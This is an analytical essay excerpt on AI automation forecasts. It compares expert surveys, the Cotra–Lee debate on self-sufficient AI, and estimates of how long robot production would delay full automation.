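In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey on the subject. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another group the same thing about every occupation, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions include physical work, so the 69-year difference is not the gap between cognitive and full automation that it appears to be.

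Both questions covered physical work and were about feasibility rather than adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers should have been close. The 69-year difference seems to come mostly from how respondents understood the questions.

Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the groups. The occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Only the task group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical handling when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

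If physical work explained most of the gap, people should have expected manual jobs to be automated last. Grace and colleagues asked the occupation group to name a job that would be among the last automated, and the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. Some healthcare jobs involve skilled handwork, but no building or repair jobs were near the top of the list.

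The estimated date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task depended on the form of the answer. It was 17 years away when people named the year themselves and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. That 17-year difference is longer than most of the robot-building delays in the table.

The same researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27. That order now looks wrong, because by August 2026, according to Binder, AI systems had begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems, while robots can still do little of an ordinary repairer's job. Forecasts that put all tasks on a single timeline may therefore have been too late for cognitive tasks but not for physical ones.

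A newer survey deliberately excludes physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an expert panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, for artificial general intelligence. It defines this as AI that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, the median date was 2047.

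Subtracting one survey's date from the other's doesn't give a meaningful estimate of how much physical work delays full automation. Experts in the 2026 survey put the automation of non-physical work at 2050, while researchers in the 2023 survey put the automation of all work at 2047, so the delay would be minus three years. To measure the delay, a survey would have to ask the same people about both events, and ask separately when machines will be able to do the work and when they will be doing it.

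Experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) expect the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, or about 4% if AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, they also expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. The forecast does not directly contradict Binder's model, because "many" tasks is far fewer than all of them. But it implies that experts expect either slow adoption or severe shortages of whatever AI cannot do.

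### How long AI would need people

In the Asterisk discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee forecast a stricter event, "self-sufficient AI". This means AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and keep expanding if every human died. Such systems would not need to cut hair or teach children, but they could not rely on anyone in their supply chain.

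Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. This is slightly slower than the 6 to 18 years that the formula above gives for the same range. The other 30 to 40 of his 50 years pass before anyone has the prototype, so his disagreement with Cotra is mainly about when robots will be good enough and less about how long it takes to build them.

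Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are not very useful because of their control software. If so, progress in AI will fix the problem, and the bodies already in production will quickly become useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate in touch, balance, energy use and above all repair, since a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth owning. He accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but does not think anyone can predict reliability that way. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and nobody could tell how long the next step would take.

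Lee also expects a long period in which machines do 95% to 99% of a job and people do the rest. A worker might carry parts to a robot arm bolted to the floor, because that is cheaper than an arm that can walk. Much of the remaining work is scattered geographically, so if a mine in Chile needs somebody for the 1% that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Lee thinks an AI-run society would still need tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra can imagine thousands of people working alongside millions of robots.

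They agree that a weaker milestone would come earlier, in which AI plans everything and people with cameras and earpieces do the manual work. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything cheaply, though he hopes people would refuse.

Knowledge that nobody has written down could add another delay. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that firms will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is so profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her argument is stronger for chip plants than for their thousands of less profitable suppliers, where it relies on robots becoming general enough to handle jobs that nobody trained them for.

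### Omissions that make forecasts too late

GATE also leaves out technological progress that would bring automation forward. It holds other technology constant, so AI in the model never takes over research into better machines, materials or factories. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that this could make its estimates too conservative. Epoch AI left this progress out partly because it can make growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's calculations cannot handle.

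Better robot design would shorten the wait for robots. If AI engineers doubled the work each robot did, the world would need half as many, which would save one doubling, or 6 to 16 months. A tenfold improvement would save 1.7 to 4.4 years. Faster production would help more. If simpler joints and quicker factory construction cut the doubling time from ten months to five, the 11-year wait would fall to about 6 years.

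Firms could also change the work to suit the robots. Binder points out that a tool mounted directly on a robot's arm does not need fingers to grip it and pull its trigger. This could let robots take over factory work before they have good hands.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* considers changes in production methods that could roughly double the growth rate of an automated economy. These changes would shorten the time it takes for robots to become abundant once capable ones exist, but not the time it takes to develop capable ones.

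AI might skip conventional robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work towards developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds this hard to rule out, while Lee thinks it might take decades.

Faster AI research can lengthen the delay between the automation of cognitive work and full automation. If AI speeds up AI research more than it speeds up factory building, AI will master cognitive work earlier, but robot makers will have had less time to expand by then. Full automation would still come sooner than it would without the faster research.

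### A few years beside a few decades

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are at least that uncertain, since the middle half of their forecast covers 26 years. But a delay still moves all the possible dates later, however widely they are spread.

This estimate accepts the experts' forecast and assumes, as Binder expects, that AI can control robots as soon as it can do non-physical work. If robot makers started to expand only then, from 50,000 robots a year, and doubled output every ten months, machines would do all physical work about 11 years later. The median date for full automation would move from 2050 to 2061, and the chance of full automation by 2050 would fall from 50% to 25%. With a five-year delay, that chance would be about 39%. All these figures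 are conditional on AI meeting the experts' definition before 2100.

At the opposite extreme, makers expand at the same rate from now on, whatever happens to the software. They would have built 500 million robots by late 2037. The wait for robots would be almost eight years if AI could control them by 2030, but there would be no wait if AI could control them only in 2050, because the robots would already exist. With a doubling time of 16 months, the robots would be ready in about 2043.

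Reality should fall between these cases, since few people will buy robots by the tens of millions before they can do most jobs, but some will buy robots that can do a few. The delay therefore depends on when AI arrives. Binder's remark is close to right if human-level AI arrives in 2050, but if it arrives in 2030, building the robots could take longer than the time until AI arrives.
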